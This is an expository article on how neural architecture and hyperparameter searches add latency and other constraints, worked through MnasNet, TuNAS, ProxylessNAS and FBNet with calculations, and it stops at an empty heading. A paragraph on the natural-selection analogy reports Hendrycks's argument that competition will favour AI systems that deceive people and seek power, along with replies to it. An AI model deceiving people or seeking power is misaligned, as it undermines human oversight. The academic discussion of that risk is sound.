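# Constraints and secondary objectives in neural architecture and hyperparameter search

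## Outer-loop search and what it means to add a second criterion

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's structure, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Hyperparameter optimization (HPO) automates the choice of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In both, a program trains many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. The obvious score is accuracy, but a network on a phone also has to respond quickly, and a network that screens loan applicants should not make most of its mistakes on one group, so researchers have added requirements like these to the score.

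The result of a search with a second criterion depends a good deal on how the designer included that criterion. The finished network may satisfy it. The network may fall short because the search accepted a worse score on the second criterion in exchange for accuracy, at a rate the designer chose. Or it may satisfy the criterion during the search but not afterwards, because the measurement was poor, the metric was narrow or the data changed.

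### The two loops

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled photographs of birds and wants a network that names the species. It sets aside 1,000 as a validation set, for choosing among candidates, and another 1,000 as a test set, which nobody uses until the end. The outer loop proposes a network, say eight layers of 64 units with a learning rate of 0.01. The inner loop trains it on the remaining 8,000 photographs. It does this by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that turn an image into an answer, to reduce the error. The trained network gets 71 percent of the validation photographs right. The outer loop records this score, proposes a twelve-layer network and has it trained from scratch. This one gets 74 percent, so the outer loop keeps it, alters it and repeats the process. After a few hundred rounds, the team takes the best network and scores it once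 on the test set.

Fitness is the score or ranking the outer loop uses to decide which candidates to keep. Here, it is validation accuracy alone.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this arrangement as one optimization problem nested inside another. Write λ for the outer choices and θ for the weights. Then:

- inner problem: θ\*(λ) = the θ that minimizes the training loss L_train(θ, λ)
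- outer problem: choose the λ that minimizes the validation loss L_val(θ\*(λ), λ)

In practice the inner loop rarely reaches an exact minimum, so each score depends on the particular training run. The team also scores every candidate on the same 1,000 validation photographs. Among several hundred candidates, a few will do well partly by luck, and the search will favour them. The team therefore needs a separate test set. For the same reason, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) warn in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that any use of test data during the search makes the final estimate too optimistic.

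Searches differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate. Random search draws candidates without using earlier results, and it is harder to beat than one might expect. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, picks the better ones as parents, makes offspring by recombining two parents or randomly altering one, and discards enough candidates to keep the population size constant. Bayesian optimization, as described in *Bayesian Optimization for Enhanced Language Models* (2025), fits a statistical model to the validation scores so far, uses it to pick promising settings, trains a network with them, and adds the new score to the model's data.

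Training every candidate fully takes a lot of compute. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) describe a common shortcut in *HERCULES*, a survey of NAS methods. The search trains one large network, called a supernet, and uses its shared weights to score many candidate architectures. Other searches predict accuracy with a fast statistical model, or from properties of the untrained network. The fitness is then an estimate of what a candidate would score after proper training, and it can be wrong.

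An added criterion is anything besides predictive performance that enters the fitness. In the simplest case, it acts only through selection. If the team adds speed to the fitness of its bird classifiers, the inner loop still uses gradient descent to reduce classification error, with no information about speed, and the outer loop then favors the faster networks when it selects which to keep. The outer loop is therefore convenient for quantities that nobody has a usable formula for, such as milliseconds on a particular phone, because the search needs only the measured value. Karl and colleagues distinguish this from multi-objective machine learning, in which the training of the weights itself optimizes several objectives. The distinction is not entirely sharp, since ordinary training often minimizes error plus η times a penalty on large weights, which is already a compromise between two objectives,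 and η is one of the settings that HPO chooses.

### Three networks, three winners

Suppose the search has produced three bird classifiers, and the team now also cares about latency, the time a network takes to process one input on a given device. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Network | Accuracy | Latency | Accuracy minus 0.05 × latency | Within 70 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 78% | 100 ms | 73 | no |
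| Medium | 73% | 60 ms | 70 | yes |
| Small | 70% | 20 ms | 69 | yes |

Scalarization combines several criteria into one number. The simplest version subtracts a penalty for latency: fitness = accuracy − w × latency, with accuracy in percentage points and latency in milliseconds. At w = 0.05, Large wins. The weight w is an exchange rate, the loss in one criterion that a small gain in another can offset. Here, each millisecond saved offsets a loss of a twentieth of a point of accuracy. If w rises to 0.2, Small wins with 66, against 61 for Medium and 58 for Large. The weight also depends on the units, so switching from milliseconds to seconds without changing w makes the penalty a thousand times smaller. The exchange rate is constant in a weighted sum but can vary in other formulas. The reward in MnasNet, a Google search for phone networks, multiplies accuracy by a power of latency, so it trades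 percentage changes in accuracy against percentage changes in latency.

No value of w makes Medium win. Large wins when w is below 0.1, Small wins when it is above 0.1, and at exactly 0.1 they tie at 68, ahead of Medium's 67. On a plot of accuracy against latency, Medium lies below the straight line joining Small and Large, so no weighted sum can select it. The Tchebycheff method, a different scalarization, can. It takes the best value on each criterion (here 78 percent and 20 ms), weights each network's shortfalls from those values, and scores the network by its larger weighted shortfall, with lower scores being better. If each missing percentage point counts 1 and each extra millisecond counts 0.1, Large scores 8 for its 80 extra milliseconds and Small scores 8 for its eight missing points. Medium's weighted shortfalls are 5 and 4, so it wins with a score of 5.

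A hard constraint, a limit that a candidate must meet before the search will accept it, leads to Medium more directly. If the team allows 70 ms, Large is excluded and Medium is the more accurate of the two that remain. Reducing latency further below the limit earns no credit, so Medium at 60 ms has no advantage over a rival at 69 ms, and no gain in accuracy, however large, justifies exceeding the limit. Karl and colleagues count this as a scalarization too, under the name ε-constraint method, because only one criterion is left to optimize.

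Designers can also set a soft constraint, a limit that a candidate may break in exchange for lower fitness. If the penalty is 0.05 points for every millisecond over 70, Large loses 1.5 points and still wins with 76.5, despite breaking the limit. Medium overtakes it only when the penalty exceeds a sixth of a point per millisecond. Readers therefore need to see the formula to know whether a search described as having a "constraint" can select a candidate that breaks it.

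Pareto ranking needs neither a weight nor a limit. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If Small took 60 ms, Medium would dominate it, because Medium would be equally fast and three points more accurate. The Pareto front is the set of scores of all candidates that no other candidate dominates. No network in the table dominates another, so the front contains the scores of all three. An evolutionary algorithm can use Pareto ranking by changing only its selection step, so that it ranks the population in successive fronts (non-dominated sorting) instead of by a single score. Random search can also produce a front, by removing the dominated candidates at the end. In either case, the front covers only the candidates the search tried, and better ones may exist.

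With a front, a person makes the final choice. Someone comparing these three networks might choose Small after noticing that going from Large to Medium loses five points to save 40 ms, while going from Medium to Small loses only three points to save another 40 ms. That person is still applying an exchange rate between points and milliseconds, but may never write it down.

Karl and colleagues favour searches that return a Pareto front, because people often cannot say what trade-off they want before they have seen the alternatives. That seems right for a team with no fixed speed requirement. If the app is useless above 70 ms, though, training spent on refining slower networks is largely wasted, and a limit expresses the need better. Dominance also filters out fewer candidates as criteria are added, because a candidate that beats all the others on any one criterion is never dominated. Many searches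 combine a Pareto front with limits. In Gambella and colleagues' general formula for hardware-aware NAS, which takes account of the device, the search looks for a Pareto trade-off between accuracy and several costs, subject to a maximum for each cost and a minimum accuracy. The minimum rules out networks that are efficient but too inaccurate to use.

### What to ask of a result

The statement that a search "took latency into account" leaves at least four questions open.

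- Does the selected network meet the stated limit? Large won under the soft constraint at 100 ms, against a limit of 70.
- At what exchange rate does the fitness give the criterion up? If a small weight lets a slow network win, the search has done what its formula asked, and the formula is the thing to change. If the network is slow in spite of a steep charge, the search may have had no fast and accurate candidates to choose from.
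- Does the result hold on new data and real devices? The search saw one validation set, and it may never have run a candidate on the phone in question.
- Does it hold for a near relative of the metric that was not in the fitness? A search can hold down the number of arithmetic operations and still return a network that is slow or drains the battery. Equal error rates across groups do not guarantee equal approval rates, and a network that resists one method of altering images to fool it may fail against another.

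How well a result carries over to new data depends on the kind of criterion. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) separates model-based costs, such as model size and inference time, from data-based costs, such as prediction error and measures of fairness. A network's size does not change with new data. Latency usually doesn't either, except in networks that stop early on easy inputs, but it also depends on the device and can change a great deal on a new phone. Many searches estimate latency by adding up stored timings for each layer from a lookup table instead of timing the whole network, and the estimate can be inaccurate.

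Fairness and robustness are estimated from a sample, so they carry sampling error, unlike the number of weights, which can be counted exactly. If a network is wrong about 10 percent of the people in one group, and the validation set holds 100 of them, the standard error of that figure is 3 percentage points. A search that demands a gap of less than 2 points between this group and another is selecting partly on noise, and the more candidates it compares, the more likely it is that the winner met the limit only by chance. Feurer and colleagues point out that a candidate can satisfy a constraint on the validation set and violate it on the test set. A candidate can also be on the Pareto front for the validation data but not for the test data.

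### The comparison with natural selection

These searches also bear on a dispute about whether AI development resembles natural selection. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power, much as evolution favours selfish organisms. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that domestication is the closer parallel because people decide which systems get copied and by what criteria, though they add that domesticated systems need not be safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also prefers the comparison to animal breeding, since developers can deliberately shape training. An outer loop with several fitness criteria is a small, literal case of this, because it has a designer, which evolution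 lacked, who can include speed, fairness and robustness alongside accuracy. Breeding also shows the risk of narrow metrics, since breeders selected pugs for flat faces and many of the dogs struggle to breathe. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, excludes architecture and hyperparameter search from the evolution analogy because such a search adjusts a handful of legible settings in code that people wrote, whereas evolution designed the brain from scratch. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, adds that developers put their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of small ones with varied architectures. If Byrnes and Pope are right, these searches are good evidence about what selection does with criteria that a designer wrote down, but much weaker evidence about how a large model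 acquires its goals.

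## MnasNet: latency inside the reward

In 2018 a team at Google built MnasNet, a search for image classifiers that would run on phones, and included latency in each candidate's score. The networks it found are also called MnasNet. An earlier Google search, NASNet, had selected for accuracy alone. Its network correctly classified 74.0 percent of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but took 183 ms per image on a Pixel phone. MobileNetV2, which Google engineers had designed by hand for phones, got 72.0 percent right and took 75 ms. Google has since moved on to other methods, but several later searches copied the MnasNet formula. It is short enough that a reader can use a calculator to check which networks it favours.

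### One round of the search

Tan (2018), in *MnasNet*, Google's announcement of the work, describes three components: a controller that proposes networks, a trainer that measures their accuracy, and an engine that times them on real phones. One round of the search runs like this:

1. The controller, itself a small recurrent neural network, writes out a design one choice at a time. The design consists of a sequence of blocks, and the controller decides what the layers in each block look like.
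2. The trainer builds the network and trains it for five epochs, or passes through the training images. It then measures accuracy on images that it held back.
3. A Pixel 1 phone runs the network, and the program records the latency.
4. The program combines accuracy and latency into a single number, the reward.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller, so that the choices behind high-reward networks become more likely in later rounds.

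The controller sampled about 8,000 networks, and the team fully trained the 15 best. Full training takes hundreds of epochs, so the search ranked networks by a rough, early estimate of their accuracy. It still took a lot of compute. When Chen, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) reused the controller for a different task in *MnasFPN*, they sampled about 10,000 networks, each of which took roughly an hour on one of Google's TPU chips.

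Latency enters only at step 4. The team measured it on a real phone instead of estimating it from counts of arithmetic operations, which predict it poorly.

### The exchange rate in the exponent

The reward multiplies accuracy by a power of latency:

- reward = ACC × (LAT / T)^w
- w = α if LAT is at or below T, and w = β if LAT is above T

ACC is the accuracy, LAT is the measured latency and T is the target latency, which the team set to 75 ms. The exponents α and β are both zero or negative, so a slower network never gets a higher reward than a faster one with the same accuracy. The team used α = β = −0.07 in its main setting.

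That number comes from a rule of thumb. The team had observed that doubling a network's latency usually buys about 5 percent more accuracy in relative terms (from 70 percent to 73.5, say). It wanted two networks that differ in just this way to earn the same reward. If one has accuracy a and latency l, and the other has accuracy 1.05a and latency 2l, then:

- a × (l / T)^β = 1.05a × (2l / T)^β
- 1 = 1.05 × 2^β
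- β = −log 1.05 / log 2 ≈ −0.07

The exponent also sets the trade-off between accuracy and latency for small changes. The logarithm of the reward is log ACC + w × log LAT, plus a constant, so a 1 percent rise in latency lowers the reward by about 0.07 percent, and a relative gain of 0.07 percent in accuracy restores it. For a network with 75 percent accuracy at 75 ms, offsetting one extra millisecond takes a gain of about 0.07 percentage points in accuracy. At 150 ms and the same accuracy, it takes half that gain.

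When α and β are equal, the ranking of networks depends on that shared exponent but not on the target T. Dividing every latency by T multiplies every reward by the same factor, so a target of 40 ms or 200 ms would order any two networks as 75 ms does. The target affects the ranking only when α and β differ, because the penalty for latency then changes at T.

The three invented bird classifiers in the opening example had 78 percent accuracy at 100 ms, 73 at 60, and 70 at 20. No weighted sum could select the medium network, and no product with a single exponent can either, because on logarithmic axes it still lies below the straight line between the other two. With T = 70 and separate exponents α = 0 and β = −1, however, the large network's score falls to 54.6, and the medium one wins with 73, against 70 for the small one.

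### Three networks with almost the same reward

The team published three networks from the search. The table compares their latency and accuracy with those of MobileNetV2, and gives the reward each of the four would have under two settings of the exponents when T is 75 ms.

| Network | Latency | Accuracy | Reward with α = β = −0.07 | Reward with α = 0, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet-A1 | 78 ms | 75.2% | 0.7499 | 0.723 |
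| MnasNet-A2 | 84 ms | 75.6% | 0.7500 | 0.675 |
| MnasNet-A3 | 103 ms | 76.7% | 0.7502 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 75 ms | 72.0% | 0.7200 | 0.720 |

These rewards use the accuracies after full training. The controller used accuracies after five epochs, so it never computed these rewards, but they show how the formula scores the finished networks.

All three MnasNets are slower than the target, A3 by more than a third, but their rewards under the main setting differ by only about 0.0002. A3 is 32 percent slower than A1. Under the team's trade-off between accuracy and latency, it needs to be 1.96 percent more accurate to compensate, and it is 1.99 percent more accurate.

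The tie is so close that a slightly different exponent would change the winner. At −0.08, A1 (78 ms) leads A3 (103 ms) by 0.7496 to 0.7478. At −0.06, A3 leads by 0.7525 to 0.7502. The exponent depends on the team's rough rule of thumb for how much accuracy a doubling of latency is worth. Had they judged it to be worth 4 percent more accuracy, β would have been −0.057, putting A3 ahead. At 6 percent, it would have been −0.084, putting A1 ahead.

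The team deliberately allowed the overshoot by treating 75 ms as a reference point and letting the search explore latencies on both sides of it. A search of this kind takes a lot of compute, and the team wanted a single run to produce several networks with different trade-offs, so that developers could choose the one that suited their needs. In all three networks, the search traded latency for accuracy at the rate the team had set. A developer with a strict 75 ms limit would have needed a different reward formula.

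The networks' advantage over hand-designed ones is less clear than the table suggests. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, retrained two of the older networks with identical training settings. MobileNetV2 rose from its published 72.0 percent to 73.3, while MnasNet-B1, a relative of A1 from a search with fewer options, stayed at 74.5. The gap shrank from 2.5 points to 1.2, so about half of it came from better training rather than better architecture. The remaining gap is still worth having at similar speed, and under the main setting A1 would keep a clear lead over a MobileNetV2 with 73.3 percent.

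*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) also reports different latencies. It lists A1 at 71 ms on a Pixel 1, where the original team had measured 78 ms, and at 86 ms on a Pixel 2 and 61 ms on a Pixel 3. Whether A1 meets a 75 ms limit therefore depends on the phone and on who measured the latency.

### What happened with a steeper penalty

The last column of the table uses the team's alternative setting, α = 0 and β = −1. The reward for a network at or under 75 ms equals its accuracy, with no bonus for extra speed. Above 75 ms, every 1 percent of extra latency reduces the reward by about 1 percent, roughly fourteen times the reduction in the main setting. A3 drops far behind, and A1 stays only slightly ahead of MobileNetV2.

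This is a soft constraint with a steep penalty, although the team called it a hard constraint. A1 exceeds the limit by 3 ms, so a strict limit would have rejected it whatever its accuracy. Here it still scores higher than MobileNetV2, which meets the limit, because it needed to be 4 percent more accurate in relative terms and is 4.4 percent more accurate. MobileNetV2 would win by 0.733 to 0.723 if it had the accuracy that Bender and colleagues measured.

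The team compared the two settings on 3,000 sampled networks. With α = β = −0.07, the controller sampled most heavily around 75 ms but also sampled some networks faster than 40 ms and others slower than 110 ms. With α = 0 and β = −1, its samples shifted towards faster networks.

That shift occurs even though, under the second setting, a network gains no reward from being faster than 75 ms. The controller draws each design at random from learned probabilities, so it cannot place every sample just under the limit. If its samples center on 74 ms, some will land at 80 or 90 ms and incur the penalty. Centering them on a lower latency sacrifices some accuracy but avoids most of those penalties. The steeper setting thus kept more of the samples within the limit but covered less of the range that the team wanted to choose from.

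### How the search space changed the price

MnasNet changed both the reward and the search space, which is the set of networks the controller can propose. NASNet's search designed a small module, called a cell, and repeated it throughout the network. In MnasNet's space, the layers within a block are all alike, but each block can have its own design. This lets early and late parts of the network differ, while keeping the number of possible networks far lower than if every layer could be chosen freely.

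To separate the effects of the two changes, the team also ran a search with the new reward in the old search space. The last column shows the reward under the main setting, again calculated from the final accuracies.

| Criterion in the search | Search space | Latency | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | NASNet's cells | 183 ms | 74.0% | 0.695 |
| Accuracy and latency | NASNet's cells | 100 ms | 72.0% | 0.706 |
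| Accuracy and latency | MnasNet's blocks | 78 ms | 75.2% | 0.750 |

On the old space, the new reward cut latency by 45 percent but lowered accuracy by two points. This was a fairly good trade, because at an exponent of −0.07, a latency cut of that size would have justified losing about three points. On the new space, the search found a network that was both faster and more accurate than NASNet's. By the team's own measure, the new space improved the result about four times as much as the new reward did.

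The accuracy lost by adding a criterion therefore depends on what the search space contains. In the first two rows, the faster phone network is two points less accurate, but those rows alone don't show that the loss came largely from having to repeat one cell everywhere.

A second comparison, between A1 and variants of it that repeat a single type of layer throughout, supports the same conclusion. The fastest variant ran in 63 ms with 71.8 percent accuracy, and the slowest in 146 ms with 75.6 percent. The variants' rewards under the main setting all fall between 0.721 and 0.727, well below A1's 0.750. One variant ran in 116 ms with 74.9 percent accuracy, while A1, which mixes layer types and filter sizes, ran in 78 ms with 75.2 percent.

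Part of the improvement seems to come from squeeze-and-excitation, an option in the new search space, rather than from how the space is organized. This small add-on strengthens or weakens parts of a layer's output depending on the image, and most phone networks of the time did not use it. Without it, the search produced MnasNet-B1, which reached 74.5 percent accuracy, so the add-on seems to account for about 0.7 of a percentage point.

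### The exponent as a slope

MnasFPN, by Chen and colleagues, extended the method from classification to object detection, where a network must also locate the objects in an image. The MnasNet team had already put A1 into a standard detector in place of MobileNetV2. Mean average precision (mAP) rose from 22.1 to 23.0, while latency rose only from 200 to 203 ms. But the search had optimized A1 for classification, and the rest of the detector was hand-designed. MnasFPN searched for the detection head, the part that combines image features at different scales.

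Its reward is mAP × LAT^w, with no target latency, and leaving out the target doesn't change the ranking when there is a single exponent. Chen and colleagues interpret w as the slope of a tangent to the trade-off curve, which shows the best mAP available at each latency. This interpretation works on logarithmic axes. If the curve is smooth, a small move along it from the network with the highest reward leaves the reward unchanged. With w = −0.3, 1 percent more latency at that point comes with 0.3 percent more mAP. Where the curve is steeper, a slower network earns a higher reward, and where it is flatter, a faster one does.

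This replaces a value judgement about how much accuracy a millisecond is worth with a question about how steep the curve of available networks is at the latency we want. A designer who wants a detector at 180 ms should set w to match the slope there, but nobody knows the curve before the search has traced it. Chen and colleagues estimated w = −0.3 from a few trial runs. At that value, a network with twice the latency needs 23 percent more mAP for the same reward, compared with 5 percent more accuracy in MnasNet. They expected to set w only once because the curves for their search spaces had similar shapes. Bender and colleagues, however, had to retune the exponent whenever they changed the search space or the search algorithm.

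The slope also explains why Google changed the exponent for its smallest networks. *Searching for MobileNetV3* reports that accuracy changes much more sharply with latency among small networks, so the team replaced −0.07 with −0.15 and ran a new search. The published figures support this. Widening the large MobileNetV3 raises latency from 39 to 51 ms and accuracy from 73.3 to 75.2 percent, or about 0.1 percent more accuracy for each 1 percent of added latency. Widening the small version raises latency from 12.8 to 15.8 ms and accuracy from 65.4 to 67.4 percent, or about 0.14 percent more accuracy for each 1 percent. With an exponent of −0.07, that gain in accuracy would have outweighed the latency penalty, and the search would have favored larger networks over the small ones it was meant to find.

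A separate search for small networks can be worthwhile. When the MnasNet team narrowed A1's layers to reduce its latency to 22.8 ms, its accuracy was 64.1 percent. New searches targeting about 22 ms found networks with 64.9 percent accuracy at 22.0 ms and 66.0 percent at 23.2 ms.

MnasFPN's results also show that the search space matters. With MobileNetV2 supplying the image features, its detector scored 26.1 mAP at 183 ms. The best comparable detector scored 25.1 mAP at 202 ms, using a head that was found by searching for accuracy alone and then simplified by hand. When Chen and colleagues put latency into the reward but kept a search space like the older one, they saw only a moderate improvement, and they credit most of the gain to the new space. They also tried a far larger space, in which a block could merge up to four sets of features instead of two. This made the trade-off between accuracy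 and latency slightly worse, apparently because the controller could not explore so many options.

### What replaced it

For a few years Google reused the formula with other quantities in place of phone latency. *EfficientNet* (2019) kept the exponent of −0.07 but applied it to the number of arithmetic operations, with a target of 400 million. *EfficientNetV2* (2021) multiplied accuracy by the time per training step raised to the power −0.07 and by the number of weights raised to the power −0.05. A 1 percent increase in step time therefore lowered the reward slightly more than a 1 percent increase in the number of weights. The team chose both exponents by experiment.

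Some searches for small devices still use single-number rewards. *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues, 2026) subtracts penalties instead of multiplying, and treats neither the latency budget nor the memory budget as a strict limit. A network that uses its entire latency budget loses 20 points of accuracy, and one that exceeds its memory budget by 10 percent loses another 10. *Device-First Feedback* (Din, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the networks and scores each one by its accuracy divided by its latency on a Samsung tablet. This is MnasNet's formula with an exponent of −1 at every latency, so a network that is twice as fast and half as accurate as another gets the same score.

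On an easy task with ten categories, the best score under this ratio rose about 25-fold after one round of further training for the language model. On a task with 100 categories, the best score came from the first batch, before any further training. The networks in that batch averaged 1.25 percent accuracy on the tablet, barely above the 1 percent expected from guessing. The networks had lost much of their accuracy when the program converted them to low-precision arithmetic for the tablet, so the ratio was not the only cause. But Din and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio favours fast, inaccurate networks when all the accuracies are low.

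For its own phone classifiers, Google switched to TuNAS, the search method of Bender and colleagues, whose reward aims at a chosen latency. *MobileNetV4* (2024) used a separate TuNAS search for each size of network. Developers of language models for phones have mostly stopped combining quality and latency into a single number. The search in Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) discards every candidate that exceeds its latency or memory budget. It ranks the rest by how much they add to the hypervolume, the volume between the Pareto front and a fixed bad reference point. In *MobileLLM-Flash* (2026), Huang, Fedorov and colleagues at Meta searched for a whole front of latency and quality because the acceptable delay depends on the product and may change. They ran 200 trials and picked three networks from the front for full training. The MnasNet team had also wanted several trade-offs from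 one search, but Huang and colleagues could get them without first fixing how much quality to give up for lower latency.

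## Steering a search to a fixed latency

Suppose a self-driving car has 84 ms to process each image. A network that takes 90 ms is too slow. One that takes 70 ms is also disappointing, because slower networks are usually more accurate and the team could have used the other 14 ms to improve accuracy. The MnasNet reward suits this team badly, because the designer sets the trade-off between accuracy and latency and learns the latency only when the search ends. In several later methods, the designer sets the latency and the search has to find a network that matches it.

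### Why one exponent gives many latencies

Bender and colleagues built TuNAS for such cases. It trains one supernet and uses reinforcement learning to adjust a controller, which holds a probability for every option at every decision point in the network. They began with MnasNet's soft reward, accuracy × (latency / target)^β. Retuning β for a new search space or algorithm typically required running the whole search at seven values, from −0.03 to −0.09.

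A plot of accuracy against latency shows why. All networks with the same reward lie on one smooth curve, a contour, and the best network is where the front touches the contour with the highest reward. Near that point the contour and the front are almost parallel, so a slight tilt of the front moves the point of contact a long way. In the invented example below, the same extra latency adds slightly more accuracy in space B than in space A. The rewards use β = −0.07 and a target of 75 ms.

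| Latency | Accuracy in A | Reward in A | Accuracy in B | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 73.7% | 74.9 | 73.4% | 74.6 |
| 75 ms | 75.0% | 75.0 | 75.0% | 75.0 |
| 90 ms | 75.9% | 74.9 | 76.1% | 75.1 |

The two spaces differ by at most 0.3 points of accuracy at any latency in the table, but the best network takes 75 ms in A and 90 ms in B.

The rewards within each space are also close together, so noise in the search can determine the outcome. Bender and colleagues ran five identical searches with β = −0.07 and got networks with latencies from 74 to 82 ms and test accuracies from 74.2 to 75.1 percent. The slower networks were generally more accurate, so poor control of latency also made accuracy unpredictable.

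### A penalty on both sides

MnasNet's alternative reward setting penalizes only latency above the target. The reward's contours have a sharp corner at the target, which tends to keep the best point there when the Pareto front shifts. TuNAS still missed its target of about 85 ms with this setting. When the penalty was steep, the controller sampled networks of about 75 ms.

The corner would be enough if the search picked a single network. But the controller maximizes the average reward of the networks it samples, so aiming below the limit pays off, as it did in MnasNet's search. Suppose that accuracy is 75 percent at 85 ms and changes by 0.3 points for every 5 ms. Suppose also that the controller samples three networks equally often: one at some central latency, one 5 ms faster and one 5 ms slower. With a target of 85 ms, the average rewards, in points of accuracy, are:

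| Central latency | Penalty above the target only (β = −1) | Penalty on both sides (β = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| 85 ms | 73.6 | 73.0 |
| 90 ms | 71.3 | 72.4 |

Under the one-sided penalty, centring the samples on 80 ms is best, because the slowest sample then just meets the limit. If the samples were more spread out, the best centre would be even lower.

The last column uses the formula that Bender and colleagues adopted, which they call the absolute reward:

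- reward = Q + β × |T / T₀ − 1|, with β negative

Q is the accuracy, T is the latency and T₀ is the target latency. A network that is 5 ms too fast gets the same penalty as one that is 5 ms too slow, so the search can no longer avoid penalties by sampling networks faster than the target.

With a target of 84 ms, repeated searches using the absolute reward returned networks at 84.1 ± 0.4 ms, compared with 79.5 ± 3.3 ms for the soft reward. Test accuracy was similar, at 75.0 ± 0.1 percent and 74.8 ± 0.3 percent respectively. The absolute reward therefore did little to improve the trade-off between accuracy and latency, but it meant that one search could replace seven. In a much larger search space modelled on MobileNetV3, with a target of about 57 ms, the same method gave 57.0 ± 0.2 ms. All these latencies are sums of stored timings for single operations, which the team checked against a real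 Pixel 1.

The formula assumes that slower networks are more accurate, so the best network within the latency limit will be close to that limit. Where this is false, the reward can rank a faster and more accurate network lower. At β = −0.5 and a target of 84 ms, the penalty for a network that takes 74 ms is about 6 points, so it would score below an 84 ms network even if it were 5 points more accurate.

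### The average network and the final one

The first version of the absolute reward had another fault. The networks that the controller sampled averaged close to 84 ms, but the network it returned at the end was often faster. Bender and colleagues measured both for a range of β:

| β | Final network | Difference from the average | Average sampled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 128.8 ms | 5.4 ms faster | 134.2 ms |
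| −0.02 | 92.2 ms | 12.1 ms faster | 104.3 ms |
| −0.05 | 75.8 ms | 8.4 ms faster | 84.2 ms |
| −0.10 | 78.3 ms | 4.8 ms faster | 83.1 ms |
| −0.20 | 82.7 ms | 1.3 ms faster | 84.0 ms |
| −0.50 | 83.4 ms | 0.8 ms faster | 84.2 ms |
| −1.00 | 85.5 ms | 2.3 ms slower | 83.2 ms |

The final network uses the most probable option at each decision point, so its latency may differ from the average latency of the sampled networks. For example, if each of 20 layers has a 4 ms option with 60 percent probability and a 4.5 ms option with 40 percent probability, the sampled networks average 84 ms. The final network uses the 4 ms option in every layer and takes 80 ms.

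The gap closes if, by the end of the search, the controller gives one option for each choice a probability close to 1. In the example, it could settle on the fast option in 12 layers and the slow one in 8, which gives 84 ms for both the average and the final network. Bender and colleagues achieved this by raising the controller's learning rate exponentially, to ten times its initial value. The controller explores while the rate is low, then increasingly favors one option for each choice as the rate rises. They used this schedule for the 84.1 ms result.

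The first two rows of the table show that β still matters when it is too weak. The MnasNet team's rule of thumb is that 1 percent more latency raises the accuracy of a 75 percent accurate network by about 0.05 points. At β = −0.02, the penalty for that extra latency is only 0.02 points, so the search keeps favoring slower networks. At −0.05 the penalty roughly equals the gain, and at this and stronger values the average latency stays within about a millisecond of the target. A designer can therefore choose β from a wide range, as long as the penalty is steeper than the front.

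### Giving latency a gradient

TuNAS needs only a latency figure for each sampled network. In differentiable search, the outer loop also uses gradient descent, which requires knowing how latency responds to small changes in the design. Every layer of the supernet contains all the options, such as filters of different sizes or a skip, which passes the input on unchanged. Each option has a score, and a softmax converts the scores in a layer into probabilities. Gradient descent can adjust the scores if every term in the loss varies smoothly with them, but the measured latency of a single network does not vary smoothly with them.

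Cai, Zhu and Han (2018), in *ProxylessNAS*, replaced it with the expected latency:

- expected latency of a layer = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …, where p is an option's probability and t its predicted time
- expected latency of the network = the sum over its layers

A layer might choose among a small filter (4 ms, probability 0.5), a large filter (6 ms, 0.3) and a skip (0 ms, 0.2). Its expected latency is 2.0 + 1.8 + 0 = 3.8 ms. The derivative of this latency with respect to an option's score is p × (t − 3.8), where p is the option's probability and t is its latency in ms. This gives 0.10 for the small filter, 0.66 for the large one and −0.76 for the skip. Reducing latency therefore means raising the skip's score and, to a slightly lesser extent, lowering the large filter's.

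Cai and colleagues minimized the sum of the classification loss, the usual penalty on large weights, and λ times the expected latency. They kept λ fixed during a search. The latency term changes only the scores of the options, and the weights inside each filter are still trained only for classification.

Without the latency term, nothing in the search favored fast operations, and it returned a network that took 158 ms on a Pixel 1. Making that network narrower cut its latency to 83 ms but left it with an ImageNet accuracy of 71.8 percent. With the latency term, the search found a network with 74.2 percent accuracy at 79 ms, within the 80 ms limit. A second version of the search, which used reinforcement learning and MnasNet's reward, reached 74.6 percent at 78 ms. Each search took about 200 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 40,000 for MnasNet.

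In the same month, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *FBNet*, multiplied the two criteria instead of adding them:

- loss = classification loss × α × (log latency)^β, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6

Changing α rescales the whole loss, so it doesn't affect which network has the lowest loss. The trade-off between latency and classification loss depends on β and, less obviously, on the unit of time. Wu and colleagues measured latency in microseconds, so for a 20 ms network, a 1 percent reduction in latency offsets a 0.06 percent increase in classification loss. If they had used milliseconds with the same β, it would have offset a 0.2 percent increase.

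Wu and colleagues also had to delay part of the search, so they trained only the weights for the first ten epochs and left the choice of architecture until later. At the start, no option has been trained enough to show what it adds to accuracy, but the options already differ in latency. The search may therefore settle on fast operations too early.

### The trouble with a fixed weight

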